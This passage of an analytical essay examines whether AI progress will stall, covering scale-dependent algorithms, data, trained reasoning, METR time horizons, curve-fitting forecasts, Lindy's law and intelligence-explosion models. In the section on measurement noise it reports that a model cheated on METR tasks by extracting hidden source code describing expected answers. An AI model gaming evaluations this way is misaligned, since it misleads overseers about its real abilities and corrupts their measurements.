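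Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network works on each word, and give each one more compute than the last. The models' efficiency grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at about twice that of ordinary transformers. The first measure can rise without anyone inventing anything during those years, so a smooth record of "algorithmic progress" is poor evidence that new ideas have been arriving steadily.

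### How far the reconstruction can be trusted

The largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns, while GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. The final runs took three days on eight graphics chips. To reach the budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues had to extend their curves to at least ten thousand times the compute of their experiments, and over that range small errors in the exponents greatly change the result. When they made the gap between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller, while keeping the measured performance at 10¹⁶ calculations fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain in each case, so that finding is more certain than the 3,360-fold estimate.

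The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers, while hardly anyone has done the same for large LSTMs, and better settings might narrow the gap. But the comparison could also understate the gap, because the networks saw passages of only 128 tokens (words or parts of words), and transformers probably have a bigger advantage on long texts.

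Ho has since accepted some of this criticism. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he wrote that much of the efficiency gain attributed to a constant supply of new algorithms might have come from scaling up very few of them. But he said of an earlier version of the experiments that Gundlach and colleagues were "heroically extrapolating". He also pointed out that AI had recently improved during a year when training compute grew little, and he thought better data explained this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms.

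Nobody has measured the overall rate of progress well. Ho's best guess, which includes later stages of training, is that the compute needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives an estimate above that range, based on the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute.

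### Better data

Training data may have contributed more to AI progress than either explanation allows, and it is neither a breakthrough in the usual sense nor more compute. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment that combined a typical model design from each year between 2019 and 2025 with a typical public text collection from each year. With a budget of 10¹⁹ calculations, newer data brought a 12-fold gain in efficiency on a set of fairly easy tests, while newer designs brought a 3.7-fold gain. The two gains were mostly independent of each other.

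This is consistent with the transformer being important, because the oldest design in the experiment, GPT-2, was already one. It also confirms that the refinements since then saved little compute at small scale. But the experimenters warned against concluding that work on model design hardly mattered. Very large training runs tend to break down because the numbers inside the network grow out of control or shrink to almost nothing, or because the chips run out of memory. Much of the work since 2019 went into preventing these failures, so its main benefit was to let companies use more compute. Careful filtering of data may also help small models more than large ones, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text too.

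Gains from better data could run out. Most of the collections in the experiment are selections from the same archive of the public web, and choosing from it more carefully can only help so much. Companies can also have AI models write new training text, but the experiment did not test how well this works. Beren (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argued that data explained most of the progress in general, but saw signs by mid-2025 that new algorithms were contributing more than in the previous few years.

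### Ideas that need compute

The stall argument is right that the gains came from few ideas, at least in the training of language models up to 2023. However, those ideas produced large gains only because compute kept growing. According to Gundlach and colleagues, a developer who had kept using only 10¹⁶ calculations might have gained only about 20-fold from a decade of better algorithms, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law alone would bring in ten years. A developer who had used enormous amounts of compute but stayed with LSTMs would have wasted nearly all of it. Breakthroughs and compute multiplied each other's effects, so the gains can't be neatly divided between them.

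Similar patterns occur elsewhere in computer science. Ho and colleagues cite a survey of more than 100 important families of algorithms, which found that many had stagnated while others had improved massively. The improvements mattered most on large problems. It may therefore be quite normal for a field to have few successful ideas, and for the value of those ideas to depend on scale.

AI research could therefore stall for lack of compute as well as for lack of a new idea. If compute stopped growing, existing ideas would stop yielding larger gains, and much of what people now measure as algorithmic progress would stop too. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) forecast that compute growth would slow around 2029, as investment or chip production reached its limit, and that AI progress would slow perhaps two or three years later. But as long as compute grows,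 one good idea can keep producing gains for years. Companies were still getting better results from the transformer nine years after its invention.

Compute also affects how soon researchers recognise a breakthrough. Kaplan's team recommended the wrong balance between model size and training data, partly because their experiments were too small to reveal the right one. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some designs might do worse than today's at small scale but better at large scale. A researcher with a small budget would reject them. If the next paradigm is such a design, a thousand clever automated researchers might overlook it until they could run large experiments.

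Trained reasoning may be a case where scale turned an old idea into a breakthrough. Reinforcement learning needs a model that sometimes succeeds, because otherwise there is nothing to reward. As Beren explains, language models had become good enough to succeed occasionally at the tasks developers set them by the time developers trained them to reason. Reinforcement learning on such tasks would probably have failed with the models of 2019, however many researchers had worked on it. This counts against the second premise of the stall argument, that extra compute does little to speed up breakthroughs.

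### The speed-up of 2024

Trained reasoning is also the best-measured breakthrough so far. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023 and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The growth of METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024.

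Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight possible shapes of progress, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date, by checking how well each predicted later results. On three of four measures, two straight lines described progress best, one for models trained to reason and one for other models. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several accelerating curves also did well, so the exact shape remains uncertain.

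Trained reasoning probably explains most of the speed-up, but perhaps not all of it. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, five months after the index appears to start rising faster. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the score of Anthropic's best model rises from 126.6 in February 2024 to 134.1 in October, and neither model was a reasoning model. That is faster than 8 points a year, though the margins of error are wide enough that the difference could be due to chance. Several other things changed around the same time, including how much compute models used while answering.

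A comparison of two OpenAI models shows the effect of trained reasoning. GPT-4.5, the company's largest model when it was released in February 2025, had no trained reasoning and scored 137, while the reasoning model o1 had scored 142 two months earlier. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that, on three mathematics and science tests, early reasoning models gained roughly as much as they would have from ten times the initial training compute. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, notes that Epoch AI attributes only about half of this gain to the additional training. The other half comes from longer thinking, which costs money each time someone uses the model. Trained reasoning, too, is therefore partly a way to make more compute useful.

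Progress accelerated on three of the four measures. Those three mostly concern mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. The fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect.

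Since September 2024, the best score has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year according to Epoch AI, compared with 6 points a year for models without trained reasoning. One breakthrough therefore seems to have made progress faster without making it accelerate continuously, though this depends on how the index is built. *General capability* argues that the spacing of the index's points, like that of IQ points, depends on modelling assumptions, so 14 points at the top may not be the same amount of progress as 14 points lower down.

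A period of faster progress can also end. Companies at first used relatively little compute for reasoning training, so they could increase the amount very quickly. Redwood Research expected that progress might slow once this training used as much compute as was available. By September 2026, two years after the first reasoning models, the index had not yet shown such a slowdown.

### Does AI need another idea?

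Several prominent researchers think that AI needs a new breakthrough. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, argues that language models will not lead to human-level AI, because predicting text does not teach a machine enough about how the physical world works or how to plan in it. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds a different kind of model. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts that neural networks alone will ever be reliable, and wants to combine them with programs that follow explicit rules. Marcus is asking for a larger breakthrough than LeCun, since according to Astral Codex Ten he looks partly outside deep learning for the missing idea, while LeCun thinks it could still lie within deep learning.

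Ilya Sutskever's doubts about scaling carry particular weight because he helped create both modern deep learning and OpenAI's early language models. In a podcast interview in November 2025, he said that AI was leaving an age of scaling and returning to an age of research. He did not believe that a hundred times more compute would transform what the models could do, mainly because they generalise far worse than people do. He compared them to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours but may well have a less successful career than a gifted student who practised for only 100.

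Patel (2026), who hosted that interview, takes a similar view in *The sample efficiency black hole*. Patel doubts that AI has become much better in recent years at learning from fewer examples, and suspects that companies have mainly widened and improved the training data. If so, models become good at whatever their developers can supply examples of, but they still can't pick up an unfamiliar job quickly. AI research requires that ability more than most work does, because nobody can supply examples of a discovery that hasn't been made yet.

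The sceptics' track record is mixed. Marcus published his essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, a year before GPT-4, and models have since learned to do many things that sceptics thought scaling would not deliver. But he mainly complained about reliability, and in Hong's test of real office work, none of the latest models met her employer's standard. Companies have also partly followed his advice, since their models now write and run ordinary programs and check proofs in Lean. LeCun's argument from the physical world seems weaker for AI research, which takes place almost entirely on computers.

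Alexander defends the opposite view. He argues that language models still improve with scale, so companies have little reason to risk trying something else. In the past, new paradigms let scaling continue after an old one had stopped using compute efficiently. If language models did stop improving, he expects a few months of confusion while companies tried existing proposals, after which progress would resume from where it left off. He adds that the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT were spent mostly on scaling up, whereas a new design could use today's chips and data centres almost at once. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) also partly answers Patel. It looks for data shortages that would stop AI progress from accelerating and concludes that they would only slow it down.

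Alexander's point about chips fits the evidence on scale-dependence well, because the compute needed for an idea that works only at large scale would already exist. His "few months" is harder to defend, because it assumes that the right proposal already exists and that companies could quickly tell it from the wrong ones. Gundlach and colleagues give a reason to doubt the second assumption, since small tests can rank designs in the wrong order. Large tests are slow, and a company can run only a few at a time. If the right proposal doesn't exist yet, spare data centres would help the next paradigm spread quickly once somebody found it, but they might do much less to speed up its discovery.

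## Can anyone tell when a plateau or the next breakthrough will come?

One way to predict when a plateau will come is to fit a curve to past results and look for the bend, as Ge and colleagues tried in 2026 with AI's time horizons. A forecaster who doesn't trust any particular curve can instead use a rule of thumb about how long trends usually last, an approach Scott Alexander defended the same year.

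### How METR measures time horizons

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure. They timed skilled people on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and then gave the same tasks to AI models. METR describes the probability p that a model completes a task with the formula:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, σ is the logistic function, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not how long the model works on them. Models usually finish several times faster than people.

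A model with a two-hour horizon can succeed every time at some two-hour tasks and fail every time at others, rather than having an even chance at each. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

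Time horizons have no maximum, unlike scores on most tests, so they are more useful for detecting a real plateau. Kwa and colleagues found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. The points lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic chart.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than real work, and thinks its human times are probably too long because the people it timed knew less about each task than professionals know about their own projects. These problems matter a lot for judging how useful a model is, but less for dating a plateau. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, correcting the error would halve all the horizons but wouldn't change the date of any bend in the trend.

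### An S-curve through 15 models

Ge and colleagues used 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. They fitted this S-curve to the horizons:

h = γ × σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

In this formula, d is a model's release date, γ is the ceiling, and the other two numbers set the curve's speed and midpoint. The best fit had its inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared. METR had also tried an S-curve and found an inflection point far in the future.

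The choice of error measure probably explains much of this disagreement. METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, while Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizons themselves. Suppose a curve predicts four minutes for a model whose horizon is two minutes, and 200 minutes for a model whose horizon is 160. In minutes, the squared errors are 4 and 1,600, so the second counts 400 times as much. In logarithms, the first squared error is nearly ten times the second, because the first prediction is double the actual horizon and the second is only a quarter too high.

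The shape of the S-curve therefore depends almost entirely on the newest models. Seven of the 15 models came out before September 2024, and their horizons were so short that nearly any curve that starts close to zero will fit them. Only three came out after the supposed inflection point, and three models are very little evidence that growth was slowing.

Ge and colleagues also fitted the two-part model, which multiplies two S-curves, one for a base model's ability and one for its trained reasoning. The fit put the inflection points at 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. By this account, gains from trained reasoning hid a slowdown in base models that had just begun, and those gains would soon slow too.

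The S-curves fitted the data well. The single curve typically missed by about 5 minutes and the two-part model by about 14, compared with 18 for METR's exponential line. But Ge and colleagues scored each curve on the same models they had used to draw it. A curve with more adjustable numbers can usually get closer to known points without predicting new ones any better. Ge and colleagues acknowledged this, and added that the comparison with METR was unfair because METR's line minimises a different kind of error.

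### What the next models did

An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the supposed inflection point with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the ceiling of the single curve can't have been much above four and a half hours. In December 2025, before the paper appeared, METR published a longer horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, which Cotra (2026) gives as about five hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In February 2026, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In May it estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

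Part of the rise came from a change in the test. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks. Most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error. GPT-5's rose to about three hours, according to the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. Raising the S-curve's ceiling in the same proportion would put it at about six hours, still only half the estimate for Opus 4.6.

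In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander lists the paper first among forecasts that predicted a plateau too early. He also includes the United Nations, which repeatedly projected that falling birth rates would level off in countries where they kept falling. The list leaves out opposite mistakes, such as Stine's forecast of near-infinite speeds by 1982, so it can't show which mistake is more common.

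Forecasters who extended the exponential trend were also wrong about 2026, because they expected too little progress. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours. By early March, after Opus 4.6's result, she thought her forecast was much too conservative.

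Ge and colleagues meant their curve "to highlight the fragility of existing forecasts of exponential growth", not to serve as a rigorous forecast. The version for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but it keeps this aim and calls for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts. They were right that a good fit to past horizons can't rule out a plateau, but their own fit was no better at locating one.

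The two-part model is harder to judge because its forecast stays close to METR's original line until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off. Its main test therefore began in the second half of 2026, when METR's tasks had already become too easy for the best models.

Other evidence from those months shows no levelling off on tasks that a computer can check. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's index, according to Epoch's Jaeho Lee, 16 points above GPT-5's score 13 months earlier. Naam mentions a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, the horizon doubled about three times, or roughly once every four months.

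METR's update of 20 November, by Kinniment and colleagues, supports the same conclusion. METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. This account comes from Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review.

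But the models did worse when METR tested their judgement. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR has only just added these tasks, so there isn't yet a long record to show how quickly judgement is improving. Choosing a new research direction depends heavily on judgement, so the main chart might not show a plateau in the ability that matters most for breakthroughs.

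After adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, Naam calculates that AI completes real tasks inside OpenAI 80% of the time only if they would take a person about 16 minutes or less. The figure for Google is about nine minutes. Estimates from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long. These short times aren't evidence of a plateau, though, because performance can be low and still be improving. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

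### Why a bend is hard to see when it happens

Even with a perfect measure, nobody would notice an inflection point straight away. Suppose the time horizon follows an S-curve that doubled every four months in its early phase. If n is the number of months since the inflection point, the horizon is this fraction of what the old exponential trend would predict:

1 / (1 + 2^(n/4))

| Months from the inflection point | Horizon as a share of the old trend | Growth still to come |
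|---|---|---|
| 8 before | 80% | 5-fold |
| 4 before | 67% | 3-fold |
| 0 | 50% | 2-fold |
| 4 after | 33% | 1.5-fold |
| 8 after | 20% | 1.25-fold |
| 12 after | 11% | 1.13-fold |

At the inflection point, the best model has half the horizon that the trend predicts, which puts it four months behind. A gap between major releases could easily cause the same delay. A year later, the horizon is only a ninth of what the trend predicts. That shortfall is hard to miss, but by then the horizon has almost reached its ceiling.

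METR considers S-curves a poor fit for a related reason. An S-curve starts out almost exponential, so early data contain hardly any information about its ceiling, and small changes in a few horizons can greatly change the estimated ceiling.

The real measurements are much less precise than those in the table. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Those limits are 3.6 doublings apart, which is more than 14 months of progress at one doubling every four months. No one could tell from a single measurement this imprecise whether the trend was continuing or had stopped a year earlier. Lee reports that METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy".

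The interval is wide because METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes, and Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest ones. METR has few very long tasks, and Cotra notes that METR more often had to guess how long these take humans instead of measuring it. Paying several experts to spend a week or more on the same task would be expensive.

Cheating has made newer results even less certain. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR treated cheating attempts, so a change in scoring rules could look like a change in the rate of progress.

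Another problem is that equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty. In an October study, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. They found that difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it barely changes. It was therefore much easier for AI to go from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

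Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They also estimated each model's general ability from the tasks it completed, without converting the result into human time. After rescaling, these estimates nearly matched METR's original ones, so the flat stretch doesn't account for the overall trend.

Their main warning is that nobody knows how difficulty rises for tasks longer than about 30 hours, the upper limit of METR's set. If week-long tasks turn out to be much harder for AI than day-long ones, horizons could level off even while models keep improving at the same rate. If there is another range where longer tasks are barely harder, horizons could shoot up during a period of little real progress.

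### Lindy's law

Alexander argues that the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand its causes. An epidemiologist who knows how a disease spreads and how many people can catch it can estimate when an epidemic will peak. When nobody understands a process that well, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something will continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

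His example is a geyser with a sign that gives the time since its last eruption. If the sign shows ten minutes, an eruption within the hour is quite likely. If it shows 100,000 years, an eruption within the hour is very unlikely, because the visitor would have to have arrived in the last hour of that long wait.

The rule follows from assuming that an observer arrives at a random moment in a trend's life. Suppose the trend is now a years old. It will end within the next t years only if more than a/(a + t) of its life has already passed. Since every moment is equally likely, the chance of this is:

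1 − a/(a + t)

In May 2026 Alexander dated the current AI trend from 2019, making it seven years old, so the rule gives a 1 − 7/9, or 22%, chance that it ends within two years. In Astral Codex Ten's second post on the subject, he applied the rule to the next breakthrough. The transformer was nine years old, so the chance of an equally important paradigm within three years is 1 − 9/12, or 25%. For an advance as large as deep learning, which he dated to 2010, the rule gives a 25% chance within about five years.

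This is a Pareto distribution, a family in which a few cases last far longer than most. Its general form gives the chance that the trend lasts at least another t years as:

(a/(a + t))^c

The exponent c sets how quickly the chance falls, and Alexander's figures use c = 1. With that exponent, a trend's median remaining life equals its age so far, a, but the average is infinite because a few trends last so long. Alexander writes that a process will continue "on average" about as long as it already has, but elsewhere he refers to the median. The average remaining life is a/(c − 1), which equals a only if c is 2, and that exponent gives quite different answers from c = 1.

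| Question | Exponent 1 | Exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the seven-year AI trend ends within two years | 22% | 40% |
| Median time until it ends | 7 years | 2.9 years |
| Average time until it ends | Infinite | 7 years |
| Chance of a paradigm as large as the transformer within three years | 25% | 44% |
| Chance of waiting more than 20 years for one | 31% | 10% |

The random-moment argument supports an exponent of 1, so Alexander's percentages are consistent with his reasoning and only the phrase "on average" is wrong. But someone who took that phrase literally would estimate nearly twice the chance that the trend ends soon.

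### How far to trust the rule

The result also depends on when the trend began. Alexander admits that choosing 2019 is somewhat arbitrary, and other dates from his list of landmarks give a wide range of results.

| Start of the trend | Age in May 2026 | Chance it ends within two years, exponent 1 | Same, exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning, 2010 | 16 years | 11% | 21% |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 years | 18% | 33% |
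| Scaling era, 2019 | 7 years | 22% | 40% |
| Trained reasoning, 2024 | About 2 years | 50% | 75% |

The right start date depends on the question. Starting in 2010 is reasonable for asking whether neural networks will keep improving at all. If the question is whether they will keep improving at the faster rate of the past two years, the start date should be 2024, and the rule then gives an even chance that this rate will end before May 2028.

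Most people also became interested in AI progress because it had recently become dramatic, so they didn't start asking about the trend at a random moment. The rule overestimates how long trends have left if they tend to attract attention late, and underestimates it if they tend to attract attention early.

Not all trends follow a Pareto distribution. If a trend is equally likely to end in any year, its age doesn't affect how much longer it is likely to last. The periods of progress that AI Impacts studied averaged 20 years, and a trend with that average length and a constant risk of ending would have about a 10% chance of ending within two years. For other things, the risk rises with age. A 90-year-old, for example, is very unlikely to live for another 90 years.

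AI progress may be more like the 90-year-old, because it depends on spending that can't keep multiplying forever. With an exponent of 1, the rule gives a one in eight chance that the AI trend ends in the coming year. If the trend survives four more years, the chance that it ends in the year after that falls to one in twelve. But forecasters' knowledge of compute suggests that the risk is fairly low now and will be higher around 2029, when Redwood Research expected compute growth to slow. Known limits like this should override the rule, and Alexander agrees that it applies only where we lack such knowledge.

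Even people with good inside knowledge may not be able to predict very far ahead. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research, with access to unpublished results and staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's finding of no bottleneck covered only the next 12 months. METR changed its view of the possible obstacles several times during the investigation, and it has little confidence in the conclusion. Most outside forecasters have less information and are trying to predict several years further ahead.

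Alexander uses the rule mainly to shift the burden of proof. He argues that anyone who claims AI will never reach some alarming level should explain what will stop it, or why they expect the trend to end sooner than Lindy's law implies. That demand is fair, but it applies equally to people who expect the trend to continue. By the same rule, a trend that was seven years old in May 2026 has only a 64% chance of lasting until May 2030, and an even chance of lasting until 2033.

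### Waiting for the next paradigm

Alexander's second post is aimed at people who dismiss the risks of advanced AI because they think it needs a new paradigm. His 25% figure is a good answer to them, since even a rare kind of breakthrough could come within a few years. It is a weaker answer to the argument for a stall, because the same calculation leaves a 31% chance that nothing as important as the transformer arrives for more than 20 years.

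AI's history includes both short and long waits between advances. In 2016, deep learning was six years old by Alexander's dating, so the rule would have given a 25% chance of an equal advance within two years, and the transformer arrived the next year. In 1976, networks with several layers were nine years old, as the transformer was in 2026. Deep learning, the next entry on Alexander's list, came 34 years later. Even if backpropagation counts as an equal advance, the wait was ten years. Two cases can't confirm or refute a probability, but someone applying the rule in 1976 couldn't have known whether the wait would be short or long.

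Alexander expects the next paradigm sooner than Lindy's law suggests. He argues that even if breakthroughs get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, fields also gain researchers, which usually keeps the time between advances roughly constant, and AI has gained them at an unprecedented pace. But the field has been growing quickly since the transformer appeared in 2017, and by his own account nothing as large has followed. Either the extra researchers haven't shortened the wait much, or smaller advances such as trained reasoning have taken the place of a large one.

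The best evidence that companies could replace a failing method within months, as Alexander expects, comes from 2024. If the two-part model is right about base models, their growth passed its inflection point that November, two months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model. The new method was available before most people could have noticed the old one slowing down. However, companies could add trained reasoning to the models they already had, whereas they would probably have to build and train a replacement for the transformer from scratch.

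How hard companies are already looking for new paradigms also matters. If they avoid them while scaling still works, as Alexander thinks, most of their stored proposals have never been tested at large scale. Suppose a company has 20 proposals, each of which needs a three-month training run, and enough chips for four runs at once. Trying them all would take 15 months, though the company might find the right one early. If companies are already searching seriously, as some of his readers believe, a halt in progress would mean that the most promising proposals had probably failed.

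Commenters on Astral Codex Ten discussed one candidate, continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from its work after release. Developers now usually fix a model's internal settings before release. One reader thought the obstacle was mostly economic, because a company that replaces its model every few months has little reason to let each customer's copy learn separately. If so, continual learning is the kind of stored idea Alexander has in mind, and companies would turn to it once scaling stopped being worthwhile. Others cited the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who argues that a system trained mainly to imitate text can't be turned into a true continual learner. If he is right, companies would need a different design, and nobody knows how long it would take to find one.

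Alexander's point that the compute is already in place is stronger, but companies did more than scale up between the transformer and ChatGPT. They also developed learning from human feedback, which ChatGPT needed and which Alexander himself lists as a landmark of 2022. A new paradigm might also need several supporting ideas before it overtakes the old one, and existing data centres would shorten only the part of the delay caused by a lack of chips.

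Those data centres might also be poorly suited to a new paradigm. Companies built them to train models on enormous amounts of text in parallel. A system that learns from one experience at a time, or from a robot's contact with the physical world, might have to wait for its next experience no matter how many chips it had.

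## Would AI that does AI research outrun the rising difficulty?

Automated researchers might find the next paradigm sooner than people would, but each discovery could leave harder ones for later. Several mathematical models compare these two effects. In most of them, progress accelerates if AI adds to the research effort faster than the difficulty rises, and slows if it doesn't.

### The growth equation

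Toby Ord sets out the usual model in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. It has one equation:

rate of progress = k × A^r

A measures how good AI is, k sets the overall speed, and r determines the shape of the growth. If r is 1, AI improves by the same percentage every year, which is exponential growth. If r is less than 1, the percentage falls as AI gets better. If r is more than 1, the percentage rises and A reaches infinity on a definite date, like Stine's curve of transport speeds. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects AI to reach infinity. The equation only has to hold for long enough for AI to far surpass people.

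The value of r comes from a model of invention that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

rate of progress = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is its productivity. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well the efforts of parallel researchers add up. Twice as many researchers make twice as much progress if λ is 1, but only about 1.5 times as much if λ is 0.6, because they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Each time A doubles, the percentage by which a fixed group of researchers can improve AI in a year falls by 24% if β is 0.4, and by 46% if β is 0.9.

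When AI does all the research, the labour comes from computers. Suppose A measures efficiency, so that doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers. L is then proportional to A, and the equation becomes:

rate of progress = k × A^λ × A^(1 − β) = k × A^(1 + λ − β)

So r = 1 + λ − β, and progress accelerates whenever λ is larger than β. In this example, λ is 0.6, k is 1 and A starts at 1.

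| Level of A | Years to reach it if β = 0.4 (r = 1.2) | Years to reach it if β = 0.9 (r = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 9.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 23 |
| Infinity | 5 | Never |

The two cases start out similar, with the first doubling taking about eight months in one and nine in the other. After that, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before when r is 1.2, and 23% more when r is 0.7.

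Ord points out that this model describes an efficiency explosion. It shows how a company could end up with a thousand times as many automated researchers, but not whether any of them would be smarter than the first. He thinks it may still be a lower bound, since the researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. But lower costs alone don't end a stall, so A could rise a thousandfold while the best systems stayed near the human level.

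### Are ideas getting harder to find too fast?

Ideas get harder to find in many fields. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) calculated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. AI research has used up some easy gains too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) mentions two, removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

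Rising difficulty doesn't rule out an explosion, though. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled roughly 21 times, about once every two years, while the research effort doubled a little more than four times. Each doubling of effort therefore yielded about five doublings in transistors. If chips had done their own research, their research power would have grown much faster than the difficulty, although they would still have needed ever more expensive factories.

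Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, applies this kind of ratio to AI. Like Ord, they call the ratio r, but they define it as the number of times software doubles for each doubling of all the research done so far, which is λ/β in Ord's symbols. Progress accelerates when r is above 1 under either definition, but the values differ. The explosive example in the table has an r of 1.2 by Ord's definition and 1.5 by theirs, and the slower example has 0.7 and 0.67.

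Their central estimates for several kinds of software, together with a later one for language models that Tadepalli cites, are:

| Software | Doublings per doubling of research |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method of planning under constraints | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning by trial and error from less data | 1.6 |
| Language models | 1.9 |
| Solving logic problems (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |

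These estimates are rough, and the one for image recognition ranges from 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson settled on about 1 to 4 for AI software, partly because most measurements leave out new abilities and improvements made after a model's main training. They then lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 for a case in which AI does the research but the supply of chips stops growing. Past researchers had more compute for experiments each year, so some of the gains credited to their work may have come from the added chips.

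Progress could still be very fast for a year if r were below 1. If the first doubling after full automation took a month and r were 0.7 by their definition, each later doubling would take about 35% longer than the one before, but AI software would still become about 30 times better in ten months. An early stall would require a much lower r or some other obstacle.

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that an intelligence explosion is an unusual claim that needs much better evidence than its supporters have given. Rising difficulty is one of his objections. He also expects bottlenecks in research, doubts that hardware can keep improving as it has, and points out that AI performance has risen much more slowly than the compute used.

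Eth and Davidson avoid the hardware objection by asking whether better software would be enough without any more chips. The objection about performance depends on how performance is measured. Ord notes that chess programs have improved roughly linearly in their ratings but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Neither measure shows how much research a better AI would add. Thorstad's demand for evidence is harder to answer, because a range of 0.5 to 2 allows both that AI research would outrun the rising difficulty and that it wouldn't.

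### Where a stall enters the equation

The growth equation assumes that progress is possible at every level of A, so it can't represent a missing idea. Ord also gives a more general version, in which the rate of progress can be any function f(A). The time needed to get from level A₀ to level A₁ is then:

time = ∫ dA / f(A), taken from A₀ to A₁

The total time for the climb is the sum of the times for many tiny steps, where each step's time is its size divided by the speed at that level. A stretch where the speed is close to zero takes a very long time, and faster growth elsewhere can't make up for it.

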